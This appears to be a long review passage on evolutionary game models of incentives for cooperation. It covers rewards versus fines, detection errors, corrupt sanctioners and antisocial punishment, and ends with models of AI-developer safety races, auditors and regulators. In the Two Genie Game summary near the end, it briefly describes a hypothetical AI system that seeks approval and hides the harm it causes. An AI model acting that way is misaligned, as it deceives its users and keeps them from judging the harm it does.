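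Rewards lose their advantage over fines if some of the money is lost in delivery. With a leverage of 0.8, the institution spends 1.375 to deliver a reward or fine of 1.1, so each reward destroys 0.275 and each fine destroys 2.475. Welfare is then about 65 under both rewards and fines when there are 90 cooperators, and fines give higher welfare when there are more.

### Welfare over an episode

Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare over an episode, from a single mutant to a uniform population. Let s be the institution's spending per recipient, a the leverage of the reward or fine, and v(i) the expected number of updates with i cooperators. As in the cost calculations of Duong and Han, half of the episodes start with a lone cooperator and half with a lone defector. The totals are

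rewards: Σ v(i) × i × [b − c + (a − 1)s]

fines: Σ v(i) × [i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + a)s]

In the public goods game, c(r − 1) takes the place of b − c.

With a leverage of 1, the payment cancels out and welfare depends only on the number of cooperators. Welfare then has a single peak, at a reward slightly above the defector's advantage g. For 100 players, according to the formula, the peak is at the reward that gives 97% cooperation in the long run, whatever the values of b, c and β. In the example, that reward is 1.38 for β = 0.1 and 1.06 for β = 1.

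With a leverage below 1, the best spending is either zero or close to g/a, the amount that just closes the gap. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with a leverage of 0.8. When selection is weak, rewards barely change behaviour, so the best reward is zero. At a β of about 0.7, the best reward jumps to about 1.2 per cooperator, and it approaches 1.28 as selection becomes stronger. If the leverage is below about 0.67, the best reward in this game is zero even under very strong selection.

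Their analysis has another threshold at

a* = g/(g + b − c)

which is 0.505 here. At this leverage, delivering a reward that closes the gap destroys exactly as much as cooperation creates. Below it, welfare can have a second local peak at a larger reward, but welfare there is negative, so paying nothing is better.

When leverage is above 1, each unit of spending creates more than one unit of payoff, so welfare grows without limit as the institution spends more. This has little to do with cooperation, since giving the money to defectors would also raise welfare. The result depends on an unlimited outside budget.

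Welfare can fall and then recover as spending increases. With a leverage of 1.2 and β = 10, it first peaks when spending is about 0.85 per cooperator, then falls by more than a third, and returns to that level only when spending reaches 4.9. An institution that raised its rewards in small steps could therefore stop at the first peak.

The best fine is zero when b = 2 and c = 1. With a leverage of 1, a positive fine can be best only if b is at least about five times c, even under very strong selection. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate such a case with b = 25c.

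### Totals and averages

These results depend heavily on adding up welfare only while the population is mixed. If a larger incentive makes cooperation spread faster, the mixed period ends sooner and the total covers fewer updates. The total also excludes the welfare that follows once everyone cooperates.

The table compares this total with two averages. All values are for 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and a leverage of 1. The last column includes the time between episodes, based on an assumed average of one mutant every 10,000 updates, and weights episodes by how often they occur in the long run.

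| Scheme | Total per episode | Average per update within an episode | Long-run average per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 49,400 | 49 | 0.2 |
| Reward of 1.48 | 52,000 | 51 | 98 |
| Reward of 4 | 49,200 | 52 | 99.9 |
| Fine of 1.48 | −98,600 | −96 | 94 |

A reward of 4 has a slightly worse total than no incentive, although it produces almost complete cooperation. Dividing the total by the length of the episode puts the rewards in the right order, but fines still look very bad. They look better only in the long-run average, because a fine scheme that works rarely has to punish anyone.

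Whether a reward is worth paying also depends on whether we use the total per episode or the long-run average. With β = 1 and a leverage of 0.6, the total per episode is highest with no reward, but almost nobody then cooperates in the long run, and welfare is close to zero. A reward that maintains 99% cooperation loses 0.71 per cooperator in delivery but still leaves welfare of about 29 per round.

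Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that different assumptions about where mutants appear could substantially change the best policy. Even with different assumptions, the total would still exclude the time when everyone cooperates, so the long-run average is the better measure for a permanent institution.

### When rewards beat fines

Nguyen and colleagues also compare a reward and a fine that change payoffs by the same amount. If both have the same leverage, rewards give a higher total for every size of incentive as long as

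leverage ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H)

where H is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 players, the limit is only 0.087. Once the leverage of rewards exceeds about 0.54, they win however effective fines are.

Fines can be better than rewards if rewards are very inefficient. In one example with b = 5, c = 0.2 and a reward leverage of 0.3, rewards are better at every size when fines have a leverage of 0.45, but fines are better at some intermediate sizes when their leverage is 0.6.

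This comparison holds the effect on payoffs equal, although the paper describes it as a comparison for any given budget. With leverages of 0.3 and 0.45, the institution spends 1.5 times as much on each reward as on each fine. An institution with a fixed budget would need a different comparison.

Rewards also do much worse on the long-run average. In the example with an incentive of 1.48, rewards beat fines only if their common leverage is above about 0.97. Nearly everyone receives a reward at every update, so even a small loss on each payment adds up to more than the damage from occasional fines.

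### The cheapest incentive and the best one

In their plots at β = 10, Nguyen and colleagues find that the reward with the highest welfare often differs substantially from the cheapest one that meets a cooperation target. In the example with 100 players and a leverage of 1, total welfare is highest at a reward of 1.024, while the expected cost of meeting a 99% target is lowest at 1.25. The larger reward costs less because it ends episodes sooner, but this also lowers total welfare because there is less time for it to add up. In the long run, the larger reward is better for welfare too.

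Part of the difference at other leverages may come from an error in the paper's formula for the smallest sufficient spending. The formula divides the margin against chance by the leverage, but it should also divide the gap by the leverage. At a leverage of 0.8 and a target of 90%, it gives 1.02 per cooperator instead of 1.28. The spending that maximises welfare is also about 1.28, so the error makes it appear a quarter above the minimum when the two are almost identical.

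### Payments on a grid

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* makes the comparison on a grid of 10,000 players, with the same game and payment rules as the earlier grid experiment by Han, Lynch and colleagues. Each simulation runs for 50 generations, and the results are averages over ten runs.

Under the local rule that pays cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour, the cheapest payment is about 2.6 and the payment that gives the highest welfare is 3.0, and both keep cooperation above 90%. Both are well below the 5.2 this rule requires when players always copy their most successful neighbour, so they presumably come from runs in which copying involves chance.

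The study does not show how much welfare is lost with the cheaper payment, because its plots scale each measure from 0 to 1. The loss is probably small. At a leverage of 1, welfare equals the payoff from the game. Two cooperators together earn 2, and a cooperator and a defector together earn 1.8, so 90% cooperation gives at least about nine tenths of the maximum payoff.

When the institution pays every cooperator at all times, the cheapest successful payment also gives the highest welfare if the leverage is 1 or less. If the leverage is above 1, spending more raises welfare, as in the well-mixed model.

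### When players reward and punish one another

An institution may also affect how players reward and punish each other. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* models plain cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders. Rewarders give up some of their own payoff to increase a cooperator's. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

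Suppose that a peer reward or punishment costs 0.6 and changes the other player's payoff by 3. The total payoffs of different pairs are then:

| Pair | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Two plain cooperators | 6 |
| Plain cooperator and defector | 5 |
| Two defectors | 2 |
| Punisher and defector | 1.4 |
| Rewarder and plain cooperator | 8.4 |
| Two rewarders | 10.8 |

A punisher and a defector earn less together than two defectors. Peer punishment can still raise welfare by reducing defection, but the gains must first make up for this loss. Rewarders create value whenever they meet a cooperator, which gives them a welfare advantage that doesn't depend on preventing defection.

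The simulations use a grid of 10,000 players and run for 100,000 steps without mutation. The institution gives chosen types of players a reward or fine of 1 unit. At a peer cost of 0.6, cooperation falls almost to zero when the peer effect is 0.4 or 1, whichever types the institution targets. The choice of target matters only when the peer effect is 3.

Cooperation is then highest when the institution rewards both punishers and rewarders. Rewarding plain cooperators as well lowers it, because they benefit from the punishers' and rewarders' efforts without contributing to them. Fines help only if defectors are among those fined. Even the best of these fines preserves less than a third of the initial cooperation, so it slows the decline but does not reverse it.

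A government might fine punishers to discourage vigilantes, or fine rewarders to discourage bribery. If it does not also fine defectors, cooperation falls below its level with no institution. Fining punishers harms cooperation more, but fining rewarders does about twice as much harm to welfare. An institution choosing between the two policies based on cooperation alone would therefore fine rewarders, despite the greater harm to welfare.

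In the model, paying only peer punishers also appears to be an inexpensive way to stop them from disappearing by drift in a well-mixed population, because the payment gives them a steady advantage over plain cooperators. In the example, one twelfth of a unit is enough to make a population of punishers stable.

### Harm outside the game

Welfare in these models includes only the players and the institution, but defection may also harm other people. For example, if the players are factories and defecting means dumping waste in a river, welfare excludes the losses of the town downstream. Those losses are a reason to aim for more cooperation than would be best for the factories.

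If each defector harms outsiders by h in each round, an additional cooperator is worth b − c + h. With β = 1 and a leverage of 0.4, the rewards needed for 99% cooperation destroy about 1.6 per cooperator, so the players and the institution together have a net loss of 0.6 per cooperator. The scheme is still worthwhile if h is above 0.6.

The same calculation can test a cooperation target. With β = 0.1 and a leverage of 0.8, raising the target from 99% to 99.9% requires larger rewards for everyone and lowers welfare within the game by about 5.3 per round. It prevents 0.9 defections, so to justify the higher target, each prevented defection would have to cause harm outside the game of almost 6, three times the benefit a cooperator gives another player.

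When an institution doesn't know h and can count violations more easily than payoffs, a cooperation target is a practical way to limit the harm, especially if a few defections could cause a disaster. But cooperation can also hurt outsiders. Companies that fix prices are cooperating with one another, and an institution that rewarded them for it would raise their payoffs at their customers' expense.

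## Errors, corruption and misdirected sanctions

Real inspectors make mistakes, and some take bribes, but most of the models so far assume that the institution recognises every cooperator and defector and that its staff reward or fine the right people.

### How detection errors weaken an incentive

Suppose the institution misses a fraction e1 of the people it should reward or fine, and wrongly rewards or fines a fraction e2 of the others. Under a reward scheme, a cooperator receives θ with probability 1 − e1 and a defector receives it with probability e2. On average, the scheme raises a cooperator's payoff relative to a defector's by

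(1 − e1)θ − e2θ = (1 − e1 − e2)θ

Under fines, a defector loses (1 − e1)θ on average and a cooperator loses e2θ, so the difference is the same. With either tool, the institution has to divide the incentive it would otherwise need by 1 − e1 − e2:

| Missed (e1) | Wrongly rewarded or fined (e2) | Required incentive, relative to perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.11 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.25 |
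| 30% | 30% | 2.5 |
| 45% | 45% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | No incentive is large enough |

When the error rates e1 and e2 add up to 1, the institution fines cooperators as often as defectors, so no budget is large enough to sustain cooperation. When they add up to more than 1, it fines cooperators more often than defectors, so larger fines encourage defection. An inspector who catches only 5% of defectors can make up for it with very large fines, but only if the inspector mistakenly fines fewer than 5% of cooperators.

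A one-percentage-point increase in the rate of either error does the same damage. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), the same is true in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

Errors do more harm under a fixed budget, because people who are wrongly fined absorb part of the sum meant for defectors. To protect full cooperation in groups of n, the budget has to grow by a factor of

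n × e2 / [(1 − e1 − e2)(1 − (1 − e2)^n)]

With 10% errors of each kind, the minimum in the earlier public goods game rises from 0.12 to 0.18 per member in groups of five, and from 0.02 to 0.12 in groups of 50. Large groups therefore lose most of the advantage of concentrating fines on a lone defector.

### Wrongful rewards and wrongful fines

In the earlier donation game with 100 players, β = 0.1 and a target of 99%, errors of 10% raise the required incentive from 1.48 to 1.85. With 99 cooperators and a leverage of 1, the institution spends the following per round:

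| | On the right people | On the wrong people | Total | Total without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 164.8 | 0.2 | 165.0 | 146.5 |
| Fines | 1.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 1.5 |

Wrongful rewards hardly matter here because only one defector can receive them. The institution fines eleven cooperators for every defector, so wrongful fines account for over 90% of the cost of fining. Fines are still cheaper than rewards, but by a factor of 8 instead of 99.

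If nobody receives the money from wrongful fines, the fines also lower welfare by about 37 per round, more than a third of the 99 that cooperation creates. Wrongful rewards do not change welfare.

Rewards have the opposite problem when cooperators are rare. With only one cooperator, a reward scheme pays about ten defectors by mistake. A policy that rewards first, while cooperators are rare, and fines later, once defectors are rare, therefore spends most of its money on the wrong people in both stages.

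Missed defections and wrongful fines weaken the incentive to cooperate equally, but wrongful fines cost more in total when most people cooperate, so the institution should then accept more missed defectors in return for fewer wrongful fines. It could do this by running a second check before fining anyone. If each check is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, the institution fines 81% of defectors and 1% of cooperators. The two error rates still sum to 20%, so a fine of 1.85 still works, but the cost per round falls from 20 to 3.3. This takes about eleven extra checks per round, which lowers the total cost if each check costs less than 1.5. A second check based on the same faulty records would help little, because it would tend to repeat the first check's errors.

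### When players misread one another's payoffs

Players can also make mistakes when they decide whom to copy. Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that players know their own payoffs but misjudge those of others. A cooperator underestimates a defector's payoff by a fraction α, and a defector underestimates a cooperator's by a fraction ε. Negative values of α or ε represent overestimates.

These are fixed biases. Random errors that average to zero would cancel out under weak selection, because the probability of copying is then linear in payoffs.

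In a large population, cooperation spreads if

(2 − ε) × cooperator's payoff > (2 − α) × defector's payoff

Each bracket adds a correct reading, worth 1, to a distorted one, worth 1 − ε or 1 − α. If the cost is quadratic, the best incentive is still twice the break-even level:

u = 2[(2 − ε)c − (α − ε)bx] / [2 − α + (α − ε)p]

Here x is the share of cooperators and p is the share of the incentive that the institution gives as rewards. For b = 2, c = 1 and p = 0.5, the formulas give these results for raising cooperation from 10% to 90%:

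| Cooperators see defectors' payoffs | Defectors see cooperators' payoffs | Best incentive at 10% cooperation | Best incentive at 90% | Cumulative cost, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Correctly | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% too low | 50% too low | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 50% too high | 50% too high | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 50% too low | 50% too high | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 50% too high | 50% too low | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

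If everyone underestimates others equally, the best incentive stays at 2c, but people respond to it more slowly, so the institution pays for longer. Errors that make cooperators look better than they are reduce the cost, and errors that do the same for defectors increase it.

Unequal errors also change the kind of game people play. When α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a constant incentive of 0.8 works only if more than 67.5% of people already cooperate. If ε rises to 0.7, an incentive of 1.1 leaves the population at 60% cooperation. An institution facing such biases has to track the level of cooperation, which it could ignore when everyone read payoffs correctly.

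The model leaves out deliberate deception. Wang and colleagues expect that the best scheme could change if people could manipulate what others see, for example by hiding their fines.

### Sanctioners who take bribes

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017. In Canada, 274 participants played a public goods game in groups of four to seven, with 10 points each per round. One member of each group was the leader and could use tax money to punish the others. In some versions, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader then chose whether to accept each player's offer, punish that player or do nothing.

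Contributions were 25% lower on average when bribery was possible, because leaders gained more from a bribe than from a contribution of the same size. A leader received the whole of each point paid as a bribe, while a point contributed to the public good returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to each member, including the leader, depending on the condition.

The experiment also varied the leverage of punishment. Weak leaders took one point from the target for each tax point spent, and strong leaders took three. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak leaders. High leverage makes fines cheaper in the models, but in the experiment it also gave leaders more power to demand bribes.

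*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models how such corruption comes and goes. Two players meet for a donation game with benefit b = 1 and cost c = 0.5, and each pays an umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines defectors 2, while a corrupt one lets them off for a bribe of 0.2. Before the game, players can pay 0.1 to find out whether their umpire is honest, and can then decline to play. Players and umpires both imitate whoever earns more.

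If all umpires are corrupt, the players settle at 75% cooperators who check and 25% defectors who do not. Checkers refuse to play, so a corrupt umpire earns money only when two defectors meet, an average of 0.05 per pair. An honest umpire earns 0.4 and others copy it. In general, honesty can return if

cost of checking < √(fee × (fee + bribe))

which is 0.28 in this example.

Once umpires are honest, cooperators who check them earn 0.2 and those who trust them earn 0.3, so checking disappears. Corrupt umpires then spread unnoticed, defectors follow, and the cycle starts again.

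With ten umpires, strong imitation and rare exploration, the theory predicts 2.5 honest umpires for every corrupt one in the long run, and a simulation gave 2.15. As long as the basic conditions hold, the predicted ratio does not depend on the size of the fine, so harsher fines for defectors do not make umpires more honest. In larger populations with more exploration, the cycles in corruption can fade to a constant level.

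### Audits, transparency, rotation and separate funding

Permanent checking would stop the cycle, but it costs each player a third of the 0.3 gained from cooperation. One published audit per umpire would be cheaper than separate checks by every player. However, players would benefit from the audit whether or not they paid for it, which would create another public goods problem.

Officials who keep the fines they impose can profit from fining cooperators. Funding officials separately removes that incentive but does not rule out bribery. The umpires in Lee and colleagues' model take bribes even though they live on fees and do not keep the fines.

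Paying umpires a fixed salary from an outside budget could worsen corruption. In the model, corrupt umpires lose income because cautious players take their fees elsewhere. Salaried umpires would not lose this income, and any bribe would add to their pay. The institution itself would then have to punish bribery. If its audits detect 5% of bribes, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the bribe to deter them, and the auditors must be honest too.

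Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested two forms of transparency. Partial transparency showed players how much the leader contributed, and full transparency also showed all contributions, bribes and leaders' decisions. The table gives the changes in contributions in standard deviations. A tenth of a standard deviation is about a third of a point.

| Return on contributions | Leader | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
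|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | −0.21 | −0.10 | About 0 |
| Low | Strong | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High | Weak | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High | Strong | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency repaired most of the damage when leaders were strong. When leaders were weak and returns were low, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made things worse. Muthukrishna explains that transparency shows people what others do, so if most leaders contribute little, players learn that contributing little is normal. The experiment did not charge anyone for transparency, so the measured benefits leave out the cost of collecting and publishing the information.

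Another remedy ties officials' pay to the public good, as Singapore does by linking ministers' salaries partly to national income. The experiment imitated this by forcing leaders to contribute all their points. This remedy also failed when leaders were weak and returns were low, probably because leaders recovered their contributions through bribes. Muthukrishna warns, however, that this treatment is difficult to interpret.

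The experiment drew a new leader at random every round to remove the effects of reputation. This rotation did not prevent bribery, and the experiment cannot show whether it reduced bribery because every version rotated leaders. Frequent rotation would also make audits more expensive, because what people learn about one official is of no use once another takes over.

### Punishing cooperators

Some people deliberately punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member. In the rounds with punishment, players could pay one token to deduct three from another member.

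In some cities, students punished people who contributed as much as they did, or more, as harshly as free riders. Average contributions differed accordingly:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised cooperation in 11 of 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of cooperators (correlation −0.90). Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and benefit fraud. Revenge was one likely motive, since people who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round.

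Antisocial punishment increases e2 in the detection formula. A central institution can avoid it by taking over punishment from players, unless its own officials also punish cooperators.

Most evolutionary models rule out such behaviour by allowing only cooperators to punish, and only defectors to be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, drop this restriction. Players can cooperate, defect or stay out, and each can punish any of these three groups, which makes 24 strategies. Averaged over 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, the results are:

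| Punishment allowed | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Cooperators can punish defectors | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

Without punishment, the three groups replace one another in the same cycle as in the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Punishment lets each group defend itself against the one that would replace it, so cooperators gain no special advantage. Most punishment of cooperators comes from non-participants. In an online experiment, people who had chosen to stay out of one game likewise punished high contributors more in a later compulsory game.

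Punishment funds can also be misused against contributors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) extends the version of Sigmund and colleagues' pool punishment model that does not fine second-order free riders, so that players can also set up a fund to punish contributors. If players cannot see which funds exist before they act, this option lowers cooperation by about six percentage points.

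If players can see the funds, antisocial funds no longer threaten cooperation. About 23% of players pay the fee of 0.7 for a fund that punishes defectors, and most of the others are opportunists, who contribute to the public good only when their group has such a fund. One supporter is enough to set up the fund, so 73% of groups cooperate. Supporters and opportunists both earn 1.3 on average, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated without a fund. In the model, the fee covers the cost of making the fund visible. The fund also always works as intended, so this result does not extend to corrupt funds.

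## Incentives for AI developers in race models

Companies that compete to develop AI face a version of the cooperation dilemma. Safety work slows a company down, so a company that skips it can overtake its rivals, even if all of them would be better off working safely. Several evolutionary models represent this race, and some include auditors and regulators, who also need incentives.

### The basic race

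*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they share if they finish together. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and completes s steps per round, but may lose everything in a disaster. The two also share a benefit b each round, in proportion to their speeds.

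In the main example, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, so unsafe work takes 67 rounds instead of 100. If nobody detects unsafe work, average payoffs per round are:

| | 10% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two safe developers | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Each of two unsafe developers | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe developer against a safe one | 137.2 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
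| Safe developer against an unsafe one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Developers copy more successful ones, and imitation favours the strategy that earns more when half the population uses each. For a large prize, this gives three zones:

- If the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33% here, unsafe work spreads and also earns developers more.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads although everyone would earn more by working safely.
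- Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safe work spreads without help.

Forcing both developers to work safely raises their payoffs from 30.8 to 51 when the risk is 60%, but lowers them from 69.3 to 51 when the risk is 10%.

The middle zone contains two games. Up to a risk of about 67%, unsafe work gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Above that, safe work is the better response to a safe rival, as in a stag hunt. At 70% risk, safe work spreads without incentives once about 81% of developers work safely, so a temporary incentive could be enough.

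The zone where safety rules lower payoffs depends on averaging payoffs per round. At a 10% risk, two unsafe developers can each expect about 4,620 from the whole race, compared with 5,100 for two safe ones. Unsafe work has the higher payoff per round only because it takes a third less time, which matters if developers can start another race immediately. If they compared totals instead, safe work would be better for both at any risk above 1%.

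The payoffs also exclude harm to people outside the race. The main results for a short race stay the same if a disaster hurts rival developers too.

The middle zone grows with the number of developers, because at least one of them is more likely to work unsafely and win. The problem can reverse if the prize is very far away. Developers who start safely and then copy their rival can then keep work safe at risks of roughly 25% to 50%, although unsafe work would earn them more. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases, again without considering the public.

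*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that AI development need not be a race, for example if laboratories share safety benchmarks and test one another's systems.

### Sanctions and rewards between developers

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models safe developers that give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. A punisher slows a rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, for example by reporting misconduct. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

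Suppose, with the parameters above, that a sanction slows an unsafe rival by 1 step per round and the punisher by 0.2. The rival's speed falls to 0.5 and the punisher's to 0.8. The punisher wins after about 125 rounds, while the rival would have needed 198. On average, the punisher earns about 82 per round and the rival less than 2.

Punishers can replace unsafe developers whether the risk is 60% or 10%. This raises everyone's payoff when the risk is 60%, but lowers it from 69.3 to 51 when the risk is 10%, an outcome Han and colleagues call over-regulation. It arises when sanctions are so effective, and burden the punisher so little, that the punisher wins the race.

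Sanctions can work even if they slow both developers equally. If each loses a speed of a, which is less than s, the race lasts r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds, and punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers if

risk > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

| Speed each developer loses | Lowest risk at which punishers have the advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

The unsafe developer still wins in the first three rows, but the prize takes longer to arrive and is worth less per round. In the last row, neither developer makes progress. This result also depends on averaging payoffs per round.

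As with peer punishment in the public goods game, other safe developers can later replace the punishers by drift and let unsafe work return.

Rewards work only if they help the recipient more than they cost the rewarder. The condition is

risk > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s)

A reward that adds 1 to the recipient's speed at a cost of 0.2 gives rewarders the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk is above 60%. But a safe developer that accepts the reward without returning it wins the race and earns 201 per round, compared with 1 for the rewarder, so rewarders remain rare. They still help because they replace unsafe developers before safe developers that don't give rewards replace the rewarders.

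In the middle zone, punishment reduces unsafe work at least as well as rewards do, unless rewards are both costly and highly effective. Rewards have the advantage of not suppressing unsafe work when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

### Paying auditors to look

A government could instead require AI companies to hire licensed private auditors. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay these auditors. In their model, a thorough auditor detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6 but spends 1 more than a lax auditor, who detects none. Companies know which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to work safely.

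The obvious scheme is a bounty for each unsafe company caught. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe work. With a payment of 1.2 per company, auditors earn:

| Companies' behaviour | Thorough, bounty | Lax, bounty | Thorough, vigilant | Lax, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
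| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. A thorough auditor deters unsafe work and so has nobody to catch. No bounty can fix this, however large, because the auditor never collects it. Under the vigilant scheme, the thorough auditor keeps the payment and the lax one loses it. If lax auditors detect unsafe work with probability q, the payment has to exceed

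extra cost of thorough auditing / (1 − q²)

This is 1 in the example. The square appears because an auditor keeps the payment only after catching both companies in a race.

A very large payment would cause over-regulation. If it exceeds about 2.8, auditors profit from thorough auditing even if companies continue to work unsafely, so they would also slow down companies in the low-risk zone. Below that level, auditors stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues consider this an advantage over a government regulator that always inspects thoroughly, which would deter more unsafe work but over-regulate far more.

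The vigilant scheme has a weakness when companies become safe regardless of who audits them. Lax auditors then earn 1 more than thorough ones, so auditing standards fall and unsafe work can return.

It also requires the government to find out later what auditors missed. If the government discovers only a quarter of the cases that lax auditors miss, the payment has to exceed 4 instead of 1. A government that monitors companies poorly therefore has to pay auditors more.

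In an example from Bova and colleagues, the value of auditing depends heavily on whose losses are counted. They consider a language model that carries a 50% risk of a misinformation disaster, where skipping safety work makes development four times faster. Auditing mostly causes over-regulation when harm to the public is left out, but it improves welfare much more when they include public harm equal to 20% of the benefit of getting AI sooner.

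### Regulators and users

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users, who decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system. Regulators receive funding only if users adopt the system. Enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 for punishing an unsafe developer. Without further incentives, a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, even when penalties for developers are harsher.

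One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This is again a bounty, and it produces cycles. As developers become safer, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe work returns. In an example where each catch earns the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishment, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators then lose their funding of 4 if they do not enforce the rules. Enforcement costs 0.5, so when all users trust regulators and all developers comply, a regulator is 3.5 better off enforcing the rules. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator is 1 worse off, and the remedy fails. The model assumes that users learn regulators' reputations for free.

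Users in this model decide once whether to adopt a system. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead models repeated use and defines trust as checking the system less often.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies whether users would choose an AI system that audits each request for potential harm over one that seeks approval and hides the harm it causes. The auditing system may modify or refuse requests, which often makes it less useful to the individual. Users switch systems as they hear about other people's experiences. Under certain conditions on how readily users listen, the auditing system takes over once its share of users passes a tipping point, provided this happens before the community exhausts its resources.

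Adoption does not guarantee that the community benefits. Suppose people care equally about dishonesty and greed, but the audit measures only dishonesty. If the system reduces harm from dishonesty by 1 and increases harm from greed by 2, the audit shows an improvement even though the community is worse off. Users may still adopt it if it is much more useful to them individually. The model has no mechanism for correcting the error once everyone uses the system.

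### People and language models as players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race. Unsafe work was again 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The winner's probability of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. People chose unsafe work more often after their opponent had done so, and exploratory analysis suggests that falling behind also encouraged it. A larger expected fine might therefore deter developers less than the models predict, although the experiment did not include fines.

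In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play this game and compared the results with an evolutionary benchmark of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The benchmark predicts that 99% of choices will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%.

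Across all three risk levels, the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but did not respond to its opponent as people did. People also varied much more from one another than most models did from run to run.

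Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so its choices are weak evidence of strategy.

The experiment tests language models as players and does not forecast what AI companies will do. It also has no regulator, so it cannot show whether fines or rewards would change the models' choices.

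### What the models say about money

Most of these models count what developers gain and lose, and few count what a regulator would spend:

| Model | Cost of oversight it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, basic race | None | Cost of detecting unsafe work |
| Han and colleagues, sanctions and rewards | Speed lost by the developers who give them | Any central regulator |
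| Bova and colleagues | Payments to auditors and the extra cost of thorough auditing | The government's own monitoring |
| Alalawi and colleagues | The regulator's costs of enforcement and punishment | The source of its funding and rewards |
| Lewis-Sandy | Reduced usefulness to the individual user | The regulator's spending |

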